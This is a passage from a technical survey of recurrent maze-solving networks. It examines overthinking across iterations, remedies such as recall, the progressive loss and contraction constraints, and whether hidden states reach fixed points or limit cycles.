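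Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the unambiguous labels, but their dataset excludes cycles as well as ties. Maze-Unique is therefore another acyclic benchmark, and dead-end filling solves every maze in it. Running the network for longer may help there because the task no longer requires choosing between routes. The corrected TRM labels are cleaner evidence that consistent labels matter, because the correction did not change the mazes.

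A maze can have many cycles and still have only one shortest route, and such mazes are easy to select. Let $d_v$ be the distance from the start to cell $v$, and let $n_v$ be the number of shortest routes to it, with $n_s = 1$. Then

$$n_v = \sum_{u \text{ next to } v,\; d_u = d_v - 1} n_u,$$

and one keeps the maze if $n_t = 1$. A dataset of this kind would have unambiguous labels and would still require the network to tell a short route from a long one.

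The table shows accuracy on Maze-Unique. The first five rows are from Huang and colleagues, and the last three are from *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026). EqR, the network that Huang and colleagues propose, is a version of TRM trained from random initial states and with noise added at every iteration.

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward, with 4, 16 or 64 layers | 0.0% |
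| TRM | 44.9% |
| EqR, 16 iterations as in training | 82.2% |
| EqR, 64 iterations | 88.9% |
| EqR, 64 iterations, 128 restarts | 93.0% |
| Transformer, every square reads every other | 18.6% |
| The same transformer, each square reads only its neighbours | 99.4% |
| Message-passing network | 99.9% |

The scores in the upper half of the table are low because Huang and colleagues shrank the networks, not because the mazes are hard. Larger networks reached nearly perfect accuracy, which left no room to measure the effect of extra iterations. All the test mazes are the same size as the training mazes, so the table does not measure extrapolation to larger ones.

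The two transformers differ only in which squares can exchange information. Salvatori and colleagues gave both about 32,000 weights but allowed connections only between adjacent squares in one of them. That transformer reached 99.4% accuracy, compared with 18.6% for the other. Their message-passing network, which passes signals between connected squares in repeated rounds, has the same restriction built in. On acyclic mazes, small networks evidently do better when they can only propagate information locally, which is all that dead-end filling requires.

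## Accuracy over many iterations: overthinking and its remedies

A network that passes signals only between neighbouring squares needs many iterations to solve a large maze. It has to preserve the parts of the answer it works out early through every later iteration, and some networks fail to do so.

### The shape of the curve

Let $A(K)$ be the share of test mazes that a network solves when it stops after $K$ iterations. On large mazes, $A(K)$ starts near zero, because signals have not yet crossed the maze, and then rises. Overthinking is a drop in $A(K)$ after this peak as $K$ increases, with the same mazes and weights. If $A(K)$ never rises, the failure is different, because the network never reached correct solutions that further iterations could undo.

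*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) traces the term "overthinking" to work by Kaya and colleagues (2019) on networks that can stop at an early layer. It also shows that the problem occurs in language models. Two models with a repeated block were trained with four iterations and lost accuracy when run for six. A third, Huginn, improved over its first eight to ten iterations and never got worse afterwards.

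Extra iterations can do two useful things, which *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) separates: preserve what a network can already do, and produce correct answers to harder problems. Overthinking is a failure to preserve. To measure preservation alone, one can run a network for longer on mazes it already solves. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, did this with the released DT-Net on 32 mazes of size 9×9. It had solved all of them by iteration 25, and still solved all of them at every iteration up to 120, four times the length of its training runs. (With only 32 mazes, a true loss rate of up to about 9% would be compatible with this result.)

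### How a network loses a correct answer

Bansal and colleagues attribute overthinking to the network either losing information about the maze, which recall addresses, or learning behaviour tied to the iteration number, which the progressive loss addresses.

A third explanation concerns the size of the numbers in the hidden state. The central observation in *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare, 2024) is that nothing in these networks controls the ratio $\|u_j\| / \|u_{j-1}\|$, where $\|u\|$ is the length of the hidden state as a vector. If every iteration makes the state 5% longer, it grows about fourfold over 30 iterations, which does no harm in training, but after roughly 1,800 iterations it exceeds the largest number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold. If every iteration makes it 5% shorter, it shrinks towards zero.

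For networks without recall, one can say something stronger. Bear and colleagues point out that the original designs have no bias terms, the constants that a layer usually adds to its output. Without them, doubling the input of a convolution doubles its output, and the same is true of the function $\max(0, x)$ and of the skip connections that add a layer's input to its output. So for any positive number $c$,

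$$T(cu) = c\,T(u).$$

Making a state a thousand times larger makes the block's output a thousand times larger too, so nothing in the block can return a growing state to its earlier size.

The damage comes from unequal growth within the state. If everything grew at the same rate, both scores at every pixel would grow together and the answer would not change. Suppose instead that one pattern in the state grows by 5% per iteration while the details of the maze grow by 3%. The pattern gains on the details by a factor of 1.8 over 30 iterations and by a factor of about 15,000 over 500, by which point the details hardly affect the output. This sketch treats the block as linear, when it is only piecewise linear, but it suggests that the network may lose the details of the maze through the same process that makes its state grow out of control.

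Bansal and colleagues measured how far the hidden state moved at each iteration on 13×13 mazes. The movements grew sharply in networks without recall and shrank in networks with it. The same happened when the input was random noise instead of a maze.

Recall helps because it gives the block the same maze image at every iteration as a fixed reference. But if the state grew large enough, the image would become negligible beside it, so recall makes runaway growth less likely without ruling it out.

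### What recall and the progressive loss each contribute

On 13×13 mazes, the accuracy of networks without recall peaks at around iteration 40 and then collapses, with or without the progressive loss. Networks with recall maintain their peak accuracy. The difficulty of the larger mazes can't fully explain the collapse, because Bansal and colleagues also saw it on problems easier than those in training. On the bit-string task, networks without recall that had trained on 32-bit strings solved 24-bit strings quickly, then lost the correct answers as they kept iterating.

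The networks without recall solve no 59×59 mazes at any iteration, even though Bansal and colleagues took their answers from the iteration at which the networks were most confident, which should give some protection against running too long. This failure may have the same cause as overthinking, though it does not meet the definition above because accuracy never rises. In these networks, a signal can travel at most one cell along a corridor per iteration. If the state begins to deteriorate around iteration 40, as on the 13×13 mazes, the signal has covered at most 40 cells by then, and many routes in a 900-cell maze are far longer.

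Networks with recall show no overthinking on 59×59 mazes within the 1,000 iterations tested. Their average accuracy peaks close to the last iteration, whether or not they were trained with the progressive loss. On mazes, then, recall prevents the collapse, and the progressive loss makes good results more reliable.

Recall alone does not always prevent overthinking, as results on chess puzzles show. *DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026) trained recurrent networks with recall to find the best move. Under the ordinary loss, accuracy peaked at 81% at iteration 30, the number of iterations used in training, and fell below 1% by iteration 50. This pattern would be expected if the networks' behaviour depended on the iteration number. With the progressive loss, accuracy was still 83% at iteration 50.

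The progressive loss varies the number of iterations after which the answer has to be right, and it stops the training signal from reaching the earlier iterations. It is unclear which of these changes matters. Zhou and colleagues separated them in small transformers with a repeated block, which learned to simulate simple machines that move from state to state as they read symbols. The transformers received the input at every iteration, as with recall. Networks trained to give the final answer at iteration 32 were always right at that iteration, but their accuracy was only 22% at iteration 64.

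Randomizing the stopping point during training raised accuracy at iteration 64 from 30% to 86%, with the same average number of training iterations. Cutting off the training signal did not help. Only one of three networks trained with this version of the progressive loss learned the task, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 27% by iteration 96. Networks with the same random stopping points and a full training signal still scored 98% at iteration 64.

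In the bit-string test by Bansal and colleagues, accuracy fell when every run started from scratch with a full training signal, which suggests the opposite. But the spread between those runs was nearly as large as the drop, and the test measured accuracy on longer strings, not whether answers stayed correct over more iterations. Nobody has run the comparison on mazes.

Networks trained with the loss that puts more weight on errors at later iterations solved no 59×59 mazes and averaged only 72% on 512-bit strings. A plausible reason is that every training run still starts at iteration zero and ends at the same point, so the network learns to give the right answer at that point but is never trained to continue from a state it might reach much later. Bansal and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary.

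### Making the block a contraction

Bear and colleagues control the state directly. They build the block so that it brings any two hidden states closer together:

$$\|T(u, d) - T(v, d)\| \le K \|u - v\|, \quad K < 1.$$

Here $K$ is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the block can stretch the distance between two states. (This section has also used $K$ for the number of iterations, which is unrelated.) After $n$ iterations, two runs on the same maze are at most $K^n$ times as far apart as they were at the start. The same bound applies to a run and itself one iteration later, so when $K < 1$, the run's steps shrink at this rate too. The state therefore settles at a fixed point, which is the same for every starting state.

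This rules out endless growth and drift, but not quite overthinking, because a run could pass through a correct answer before converging to a wrong fixed point.

The original designs do not satisfy the condition. Bear and colleagues measured the spectral norm of each layer, which is the most it can stretch an input, in 30 networks with recall for the bit-string task. The norms were typically above 1, which permits growth but does not guarantee it. In the few successful runs, the state could still shrink.

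Their redesigned network, DT-L, changes the block in three main ways:

- It divides the weights of each convolution by the layer's spectral norm, so that the layer should not stretch distances.
- It processes the maze in a separate convolution and adds the result to the state. Both runs receive the same addition, so the distance between them does not change.
- It replaces the usual skip connection $u + B(u)$, whose constant can be as high as $1 + K_B$, by the weighted average $(1-\gamma)u + \gamma B(u)$. If the layers $B$ have a constant $K_B$ below 1, the average does too, for any $\gamma$ above 0.

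The guarantee may not hold, because the usual way to compute a convolution's spectral norm, flattening its filters into a matrix, can underestimate how much the convolution stretches its input. For example, a single 3×3 filter with all nine weights equal to 1/3 has a flattened norm of 1, yet it triples a uniform image. Bear and colleagues therefore call their constant approximate.

A contraction also weakens signals from far away. Information that takes $n$ iterations to arrive keeps at most $K^n$ of its original strength. With $K = 0.99$ and DT-Net's top speed of 1.25 cells per iteration, a signal from 1,000 cells away arrives with at most 0.03% of its original strength. With $K = 0.9$ it would be far too weak to detect. Bear and colleagues therefore aim for a constant just below 1. But for any fixed constant below 1, rounding errors exceed the signal once the route is long enough, so guaranteed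 stability conflicts with unlimited extrapolation.

The constraint helps most clearly on the bit-string task. Of 30 constrained networks, 28 exceeded 90% accuracy on 512-bit strings, compared with two of 30 that used the design of Bansal and colleagues. Both groups had only 32 channels per layer. The original networks had 400 and averaged 97%, so the constraint mainly helps small networks.

The evidence on mazes is more limited. Bear and colleagues trained 14 small networks of each kind on 17×17 mazes, tested them on 33×33 mazes, and published the accuracy curves without summary numbers. The test mazes had 3.6 times as many cells as the training mazes, compared with 36 times when going from 9×9 to 59×59. Bear and colleagues moved to 17×17 because DT-L networks often learned trivial solutions from 9×9 mazes that failed on larger ones. On mazes, the constraint therefore required larger training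 examples.

### Training runs that differ only on larger mazes

Tran and colleagues trained recurrent networks with recall on 9×9 mazes and tested them on 31×31 mazes. Under the standard loss, they report an average accuracy of 73.9%, with a standard deviation of 26.0 points across runs. One run solved nearly every maze and another levelled off at 47.9%. Two runs, at 47.9% and 99.9%, would give exactly the reported average and standard deviation, so no network performed near the average.

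Neither run overthinks by the usual measure. Average accuracy peaked at 73.92% and was 73.88% after 300 iterations. But a flat average can hide losses on individual mazes. In a sample of 128 mazes, a network with the standard loss solved 66 at some point but had 56 right at the end. After first solving a maze, it was right at 82% of later iterations. In one example, it solved the maze at iteration 97 and then lost the answer 11 times.

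Their remedy, DART (distributional adversarial recurrent training), keeps the standard loss and adds a second network, the critic. The critic takes a maze and a proposed solution, and learns to score real solutions higher than the maze solver's outputs. The solver is trained to raise the scores of its outputs. Random noise lowers the probability of the correct colour at each pixel of the real solutions to between 50% and 88%, so that the comparison isn't trivial. The critic is no longer needed after training.

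| Training | Average accuracy on 31×31 mazes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 73.9% | 26.0 |
| Progressive loss | 75.0% | 16.7 |
| Blurred targets, no critic | 59.6% | 38.9 |
| Label smoothing | 98.2% | 0.6 |
| DART | 99.9% | 0.1 |

Label smoothing, which trains the network towards less than full confidence at every pixel, achieves most of DART's improvement without a critic. The methods are hard to rank from so few runs, however. If half of all standard runs succeed, a change with no effect would still produce two good runs in a row one time in four. The case for DART is stronger because Tran and colleagues also tried it with less noise, with a simpler critic and in combination with the progressive loss, and none of these variants produced a run near 48%.

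The spread between runs matters for all the conclusions researchers have drawn from the released DT-Net. The solver in these experiments has 783,504 weights, the number DT-Net's design gives. Under the standard loss, both runs solved 99.9% of 13×13 mazes, so the weaker one fell behind only on larger mazes. The weaker run would almost certainly have passed the 99% training accuracy threshold that Bansal and colleagues used to exclude failed runs. That threshold therefore can't explain why their networks with the progressive loss varied so little on much larger mazes, and some other difference in training presumably does.

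If runs of one design can differ this much in accuracy, they may also differ in how they handle loops or unfamiliar start cells. The match with dead-end filling and the failures from random starts were found in one trained network, which Knutson and colleagues chose because it performed best. A separately trained copy also appeared to fill dead ends first, which is some evidence that the behaviour is common. Measuring how common it is would require repeating the tests on loops and start cells with ten or twenty copies, including the ones that extrapolate badly.

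### A network that spoils easy Sudoku puzzles

Stability on problems like those in training does not guarantee stability on easier ones. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) studied a Hierarchical Reasoning Model trained on extremely hard Sudoku puzzles. On test puzzles of the same difficulty, the model kept any solution it found. On nearly complete grids, with one row or even a single cell missing, it often found the answer almost at once and then overwrote it, and it stayed stable only about 75% of the time. In some cases it never correctly filled in the one missing cell.

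Ren and Liu attribute the drift to the training method. The model applies its block in a series of segments. Each segment is trained separately to produce the full solution, and no training signal passes back to the previous segment. Because the training puzzles are all very hard, the block rarely starts from a nearly finished grid until late in training, so it gets little training in leaving a good answer unchanged. When Ren and Liu added a copy of each training puzzle with some of the hidden cells filled in, the drift disappeared and accuracy on the hard puzzles rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

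DT-Net's training differed in this respect because the progressive loss starts from a random point in a 30-iteration run. Late in training, DT-Net solves 9×9 mazes by about iteration 25, so roughly one in six of these starting points is a maze it has already solved. The block was therefore trained to preserve solutions. Its training data also included many mazes with short routes, so it was trained on easy mazes too.

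The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has a similar weakness on mazes. It scored 74.5% on Maze-Hard, and Ren and Liu found late instability in most of the failures. When they took a majority vote among ten versions saved during the same training run, the score rose to 92.1%, so even neighbouring versions of one network evidently fail on different mazes.

Two things limit the comparison. First, exact-match scoring on Maze-Hard counts a switch from the stored route to an equally short one as a failure, so some of the apparent instability may be harmless. Second, the Sudoku result came from puzzles much easier than those in training. The maze results include no equivalent test, which would require mazes with very short routes, and Maze-Hard has none.

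### Stable on wrong answers

A flat accuracy curve means that a network does not overthink, but only the curve's height shows how often the network is correct. That height depends on which mazes are in the test. For example, a network that returned a black image for every maze would have a flat curve because its accuracy would be zero at every iteration.

DT-Net's accuracy stays high over many iterations on acyclic mazes with a dead-end start. On mazes with cycles its accuracy is low but just as steady, since Knutson and colleagues saw no change in the outputs after iteration 30. The Lipschitz constraint would not fix these errors, because a contraction can also converge to a wrong answer. Recall and the progressive loss let DT-Net keep its result over further iterations, whether or not that result is the shortest route.

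## Where the hidden state ends up: fixed points and limit cycles

DT-Net's answer to an acyclic maze with a dead-end start stays the same for thousands of iterations. The simplest explanation would be that its hidden state has also stopped changing, at a fixed point. Bansal and colleagues wrote that their networks converge to fixed points, so running them for too long does no harm and they need no stopping rule.

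Bansal and colleagues' evidence was that the residual, $r_j = \|u_{j+1} - u_j\|$, shrinks in networks with recall. The residual is zero at a fixed point, but a shrinking residual may level off above zero. Even a residual that tends to zero does not prove convergence, since steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero but add up to an unlimited distance. Bansal and colleagues used the residuals only to sort networks roughly into convergent and non-convergent ones, which is modest evidence for a claim about thousands of iterations.

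DT-Net's answer can stay the same while its hidden state keeps changing. For a 9×9 maze, the hidden state has 128 numbers for each of 576 pixels, or 73,728 numbers, and the readout reduces them to 576 black or white pixels. A huge number of states therefore give the same picture. As Knutson and colleagues point out, the loss depends only on the picture, so training doesn't favor any of these states over another.

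### A system that never settles but gives a constant answer

Suppose the hidden state is a single number $x$, and each iteration replaces it by $-\tanh(2x)$. (The function tanh squeezes every number into the range between −1 and 1.) Starting from 3, the state runs through

$$3.00,\; -1.00,\; 0.96,\; -0.96,\; 0.96,\; \dots$$

and keeps alternating between about 0.96 and −0.96. The residuals are 4.00, 1.96, 1.92, 1.92 and so on. They shrink at every iteration, but they level off at the distance between the two points.

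A readout that returns $|x|$ gives 0.96 every time, so the system appears to be at rest when judged only by its output. The hidden state behaves the same way when the readout returns the sign of $x$, but then the output flips forever.

The system has a fixed point at $x = 0$, but iteration moves the state away from it. Near zero, $-\tanh(2x)$ is almost equal to $-2x$, so each iteration flips the sign of $x$ and roughly doubles its distance from zero. A run that starts at 0.1 passes through −0.20, 0.38, −0.64 and 0.85 before settling into the same alternation.

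### Path independence

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) argued in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* that a network can make good use of extra iterations if it is path independent. Such a network reaches the same long-run behaviour from every initial state, whether that is a fixed point or a limit cycle. For example, the rule $x \to (x+1)/2$ is path independent because it leads to 1 from any initial value, while $x \to x + 1$ is not, because its result depends on the initial value and the number of steps.

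The intuition for path independence comes from two familiar computations. Minimising a bowl-shaped function by repeatedly stepping downhill is path independent, and a harder case only needs more steps. A weather simulation, by contrast, depends on its initial state, and running it for longer does not improve the forecast for a given day. A path-independent network also needs recall to solve mazes, because without recall it would lose the maze along with its initial state.

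To measure the property, Anil and colleagues introduced the Asymptotic Alignment score. For two mazes A and B, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on each maze from the usual initial state, often all zeros. Call the final states $z_A$ and $z_B$.
2. Run it on maze A again, this time starting from $z_B$, and on maze B starting from $z_A$. Call the new final states $z'_A$ and $z'_B$.
3. For each maze, compute the cosine similarity of the old and new final states, $\frac{z_A \cdot z'_A}{\|z_A\|\,\|z'_A\|}$, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.
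4. Average the results.

The experiments used larger batches and ten initial states per maze. Cosine similarity ignores the magnitude of the states, so scores are comparable across networks whose features have different scales.

They also tried to break the property by using an optimiser to search for initial states, however strange, that would drive the network as far as possible from its usual final state. The table gives the results for 13×13 mazes and for the running parity of 64-bit strings.

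| Task | Score | Accuracy | Score after the search | Accuracy after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, path-dependent network | 0.32 | 87% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Mazes, path-independent network | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Parity, path-dependent network | 0.62 | 67% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Parity, path-independent network | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

A score of 0.32 may indicate no resemblance. In DT-Net, the last operation in the block sets negative numbers to zero, so the cosine similarity between any two states is at least zero. For unrelated random states made by zeroing the negative values of a normal distribution, the average similarity is $1/\pi$, or about 0.32. If the path-dependent maze network has the same last operation, its final states may have had nothing in common except being non-negative.

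The two maze networks differ in iteration count as well as path independence. The weaker one trained with 8 iterations and ran for 12 in the test, because its accuracy was highest at 12. The stronger one trained with 32 and ran for up to 500. Twelve iterations leave the weaker network little time to erase the traces of another maze, so its low score partly reflects the short run.

Because the search follows gradients, it could miss a distant initial state that leads to a different outcome. When small changes to the initial state have almost no effect on the final one, the gradient vanishes and the search has no direction to follow. Anil and colleagues accept that it tests only local path independence. The swapped states in the ordinary score cover a wider range of initial states.

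### Training for and against path independence

Across many trained networks, higher scores went with higher accuracy, provided the networks ran for long enough. Some other property could cause both, so Anil and colleagues also changed the training directly. They took twelve networks for the parity task, half trained with 6 iterations and half with 32, and retrained them in three ways:

- starting half of the examples from random noise instead of zeros
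- drawing the number of iterations at random, from 3 to 63 for six of the networks and from 32 to 64 for the others
- adding a penalty when runs on the same input from different initial states ended in similar states.

Random initial states and random run lengths raised both the score and the accuracy, and the penalty lowered both. Some networks trained with random initial states and only 6 iterations did poorly when run for 6 iterations. When run for more iterations, they reached perfect accuracy on strings of the training length and did nearly as well on 64-bit strings.

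Of these tests, random initial states best isolate the effect of path independence. Random run lengths also train a network to be right at many different stopping points, which can prevent overthinking even if the network is not path independent. The penalty gives the network a second task that conflicts with the first, because runs that should produce the same answer now have to end in different states. That conflict could well reduce accuracy somewhat, whatever the role of path independence.

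These comparisons cover only the parity task. PI-Net's maze training used both random initial states and random run lengths, but there is no otherwise identical network trained without them.

A network can be path-independent without reaching a fixed point. Anil and colleagues ran one maze network by plain repetition and with a numerical solver, and it reached different limit cycles under the two methods. Its accuracy was 99.98% with repetition and 99.97% with the solver, and its path-independence score was 0.99. The limit cycles under repetition were small, with a distance between states of 0.9% of the state vector's length on 9×9 mazes, 0.49% on 13×13 and 1.5% on 25×25.

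The score can stay so high because these cycles are small. Moving a state by 1.5% of its length leaves a cosine similarity of at least about 0.9999. For a large cycle, the score would be misleading. In the one-number system, two runs can follow the same cycle with one at 0.96 whenever the other is at −0.96. Their cosine similarity is −1, although they share the same long-run behaviour and readout $|x|$.

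### DT-Net usually alternates between two states

Knutson and colleagues looked for fixed points and limit cycles in DT-Net and PI-Net by examining the hidden states from iterations 3,001 to 3,400. They used 100 mazes at each size from 9×9 to 69×69. All the mazes were acyclic and had dead-end starts.

The states were first projected onto three principal components, the directions in which they vary most. On one 19×19 maze, DT-Net's 400 states collapsed into two points, and the residual was constant and above zero. On one 69×69 maze, the states formed two loops. The state switched loops at every iteration, so every second state moved around the same loop. DT-Net solved both mazes.

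Knutson and colleagues counted these patterns over hundreds of mazes using persistent Betti numbers, which describe the shape of a set of points. The method joins all states within a distance $\epsilon$ of one another and fills in the space between them. Then $B_0$ counts the separate pieces, and $B_1$ counts the loops that surround a hole. When $\epsilon$ is zero, every distinct state is its own piece, and when $\epsilon$ is very large, everything merges into one solid piece. "Persistent" means that a piece or loop counts only if it remains over a wide enough range of $\epsilon$, which excludes tiny irregularities.

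| DT-Net's states | $B_0, B_1$ | 9×9 | 19×19 | 29×29 | 39×39 | 49×49 | 59×59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 1, 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One loop | 1, 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-point cycle | 2, 0 | 79 | 88 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Two pieces, one loop | 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-loop cycle | 2, 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

DT-Net ends in a two-point cycle on 79% to 100% of mazes, depending on their size, and reaches a fixed point only on some of the smallest. Bansal and colleagues saw residuals shrink, which is compatible with this because a residual can fall a long way before it levels off.

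Betti numbers ignore the order of the states, so a hidden state that stayed at one point for 200 iterations and then moved to another would give two pieces and no loops, just as one alternating between two points would. The constant residual rules this out for the 19×19 maze, and alternation is the natural interpretation for the other mazes.

Local alternation would explain why fixed points disappear on larger mazes. The whole state is at rest only if every part of it is. A 19×19 maze has four times as many cells as a 9×9 maze, so if each region the size of a 9×9 maze independently had a 15% chance of being at rest, all four would be at rest with probability $0.15^4$, or about 0.05%. At that rate, 100 such mazes would probably produce no fixed points, and Knutson and colleagues found none.

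Local alternation would also need the same period nearly everywhere. If one part of the maze repeated every two iterations and another every three, the whole state would repeat only every six and form six points instead of two. Period two can arise easily when all cells update at once. For example, two neighbouring cells that copy each other, one holding 1 and the other 0, swap values forever. Subtracting one of DT-Net's two states from the other would show which pixels differ, and so whether the alternation is confined to small patches.

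### PI-Net's fixed points and its solver

PI-Net reached a fixed point on every maze, as did IT-Net, the equilibrium model that Knutson and colleagues trained themselves. But PI-Net makes mistakes on large mazes, and DT-Net solved every maze in their size test despite its cycles. So reaching a fixed point is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer.

However, DT-Net reaches its final state by repeating its block, while PI-Net uses Broyden's method, a solver that searches for a state where $T(u, d) - u = 0$. The solver uses its earlier steps to estimate how this difference responds to changes in $u$, then chooses the next step from that estimate. On the one-number system, the solver would return $x = 0$, the only solution, if it succeeded, even though repetition moves away from that point. So PI-Net's fixed points don't show that repeating its block would lead to them. Running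 PI-Net by repetition and DT-Net with the solver would separate the effect of the trained block from the effect of the solver.

The solver's settings also affect accuracy. Its estimate is a matrix too large to store in full, so the solver builds it from a limited number of simple pieces. This number is the rank of the approximation. The limit appears to have been 40 in the code that Anil and colleagues released. Knutson and colleagues found that PI-Net failed every 49×49 maze with this limit, so they raised it to 1,000 for their experiments.

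A higher limit uses more memory, because the solver has to store that many arrays the size of the hidden state. The image of a 99×99 maze is 204 pixels wide. If PI-Net has 128 numbers per pixel, as DT-Net does, one hidden state takes about 21 megabytes and a thousand take 21 gigabytes.

PI-Net's accuracy thus depends on both its weights and its solver, and some of its decline on the largest mazes could come from a limit that is still too low. Knutson and colleagues report that PI-Net's states settled on all 69×69 mazes, although some answers were wrong. In those cases, either the solver reached a fixed point that gives a wrong answer, or it got stuck at a state that is not a fixed point of the block. Measuring the distance between $u$ and $T(u, d)$ at the end of each run would distinguish the two.

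### When the answer changes too

Knutson and colleagues found no correlation between limiting behaviour and accuracy, and concluded that the type of limiting behaviour does not seem to matter. But a correlation could hardly have appeared within either network on their mazes, because DT-Net's accuracy did not vary (it solved every maze) and neither did PI-Net's limiting behaviour (it always settled).

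Mazes that start at a cell with several neighbours make a better test, because DT-Net fails on many of them. In *Invariant-Measure Reasoners*, Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026) ran the released DT-Net for 5,000 iterations on 1,000 acyclic mazes with unrestricted start cells, 100 at each size from 9×9 to 99×99. They checked whether its answer changed between iterations 4,900 and 5,000.

| Open neighbours of the start | Mazes | Correct throughout | Same wrong answer throughout | Answer changes |
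|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 76.6% | 17.3% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 95 | 25.3% | 57.9% | 16.8% |

DT-Net solved all 104 mazes with a dead-end start and failed the only one whose start had four neighbours. On about 65 of the others, its answer was still changing after almost 5,000 iterations, so the result depends on when the network stops. The claim that these networks need no stopping rule is therefore false for some unfamiliar start cells. However, on about three quarters of the mazes it did not reliably solve, DT-Net gave a steady wrong answer that no stopping time would correct.

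Inui and colleagues propose applying the readout after every iteration and averaging the scores, instead of using only the last state. Suppose the "on the route" score at a pixel exceeds the "off the route" score by 3 in one state of a two-point cycle and falls short of it by 1 in the other. The pixel flips between white and black at every iteration, but the average difference is 1 in favour of white. As the run gets longer, the average settles even though the state does not.

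They retrained DT-Net's readout for use with averaging, on 9×9 mazes with dead-end starts, and left the repeated block unchanged. The share of mazes with a changing answer fell to 0.4% for starts with two neighbours and 1.4% for starts with three. The share with a correct answer throughout rose to 84.5% and 28.4%, but retraining the readout without averaging had already raised it to 81.5% and 26.3%, so only part of the gain comes from averaging. For starts with three neighbours, averaging mostly turned changing answers into steady wrong ones.

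Continued movement of the hidden state is far more harmful in EqR, the network that Huang and colleagues trained on Maze-Unique. Inui and colleagues counted a run as settled if the relative change in its state stayed below 5% for the last 64 of 512 iterations. EqR was correct throughout on 98.5% of the mazes where it settled. On the 14.7% of mazes where its state kept moving, it was correct throughout on only 16.3% and changed its answer on 83%.

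In a slightly smaller version of the same design, trained from scratch with averaged readouts, the hidden state kept moving in about half of the runs, though this share varied widely between training runs. The networks were still correct throughout on 97.5% of the mazes where the state kept moving. Whether a moving state is harmful thus depends on whether the network has learned to produce a constant answer from it.

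### Stopping rules and training methods that assume a fixed point

A common rule stops the network when the residual falls below a small tolerance. In a two-point cycle the residual never falls below the distance between the two points, so with a strict enough tolerance the rule would not have stopped DT-Net on any of the 59×59 mazes. Comparing each state with the one two iterations earlier would detect two-point cycles but not two-loop cycles. Stopping once the output has stayed the same for a while would work for both, but it could stop the network too early if a signal is still travelling through the hidden state and has not yet changed the output.

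One can also change the iteration so that the state does settle. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, use damping, which moves the state only part of the way to its next value:

$$u_{j+1} = \eta\, T(u_j, d) + (1 - \eta)\, u_j, \quad 0 < \eta < 1.$$

Damping does not move the fixed points. The block acts approximately as a matrix on small displacements from a fixed point. If every eigenvalue of that matrix has a real part below 1, the damped iteration converges to the fixed point from nearby starting points when $\eta$ is small enough. The network reduces $\eta$ whenever the residual stops improving, and it stops when the residual is small.

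In the one-number system, the eigenvalue at zero is −2, so the condition holds. A damped iteration multiplies a small displacement by $1 - 3\eta$, which shrinks it for any $\eta$ below 2/3. With $\eta = 1/2$, the distance to zero roughly halves each time. The stopping rule now works, but the readout $|x|$ returns 0 instead of 0.96. Movahedi and colleagues avoid this by using damping during training as well. Adding it afterwards to a network like DT-Net could bring the hidden state to a point the readout was not trained on.

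Some training methods also depend on a fixed point. To adjust the weights $\theta$ of an equilibrium model, one can differentiate the equation $u^* = T(u^*, d)$, which gives

$$\frac{du^*}{d\theta} = (I - J)^{-1} \frac{\partial T}{\partial \theta},$$

where $J$ is the derivative of the block with respect to the hidden state. The formula needs only the final state, so the computer does not have to store the whole run. At a state that isn't a fixed point, it can give the wrong direction.

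Suppose the rule in the one-number system is $x \to -\tanh(wx)$, with a trainable weight $w$ that is currently 2. Increasing $w$ moves the two points of the cycle apart, and their distance from zero grows at a rate of about 0.096 per unit of $w$. Applying the formula at $x = 0.96$, as if it were a fixed point, gives a rate of −0.068. A training step meant to increase $|x|$ would therefore reduce it. A version of the method that saves computation by leaving out the inverse matrix also gives the wrong sign.

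Small departures from a fixed point seem to matter less. Anil and colleagues trained an equilibrium maze solver with approximate gradients. When limited to 40 steps on 9×9 mazes, the solver had an average residual of 11.8, compared with 1.4 for a network trained with the exact gradient formula, but the solver still solved 99.96% of those mazes. With 400 steps on 25×25 mazes, its residual fell to 0.016 and its accuracy was 99.88%.

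Language models with a repeated block face the same issue. *Solve the Loop* (2026) treats such a model as an unfinished search for a fixed point. It bounds the remaining distance to that point under an assumption that, as the paper notes, an arbitrary trained transformer need not satisfy. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) uses fixed points to save memory by keeping the attention data from only the final iteration. In a model with 1.6 billion weights trained at a fixed number of iterations, this shortcut reduced accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 50.6% to 21.2%. When training varied the number of iterations, the shortcut reduced accuracy little, if at all.

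### What the limiting pattern reveals about the procedure

We can learn little about how DT-Net solves mazes from the limiting pattern alone. Dead-end filling, its message-passing version and a wavefront that keeps recomputing its distances all end at a fixed point on an acyclic maze. If we added an otherwise unused feature that flips between 0 and 1 at every iteration, each would end in a two-point cycle instead, but would still find the route in the same way. DT-Net's cycles are therefore not evidence for or against either search or filling.

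Alternation between hidden states is more informative when the output alternates too, as it did in the network of Díaz Ramos and colleagues. DT-Net's two states produce the same output on the mazes it solves, so the output doesn't show what differs between them.

Path independence is more informative because, like recovery from a wrong state, it rules out plain filling, but not the other two procedures.

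Anil and colleagues suggest using the score on a single input to judge whether an answer is right when the solution is unknown. On the parity task, the score separated right from wrong answers well. The same check could fail completely on mazes with loops, because filling by messages would get a perfect score while leaving the whole loop in its answer.

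## Interventions on the hidden state

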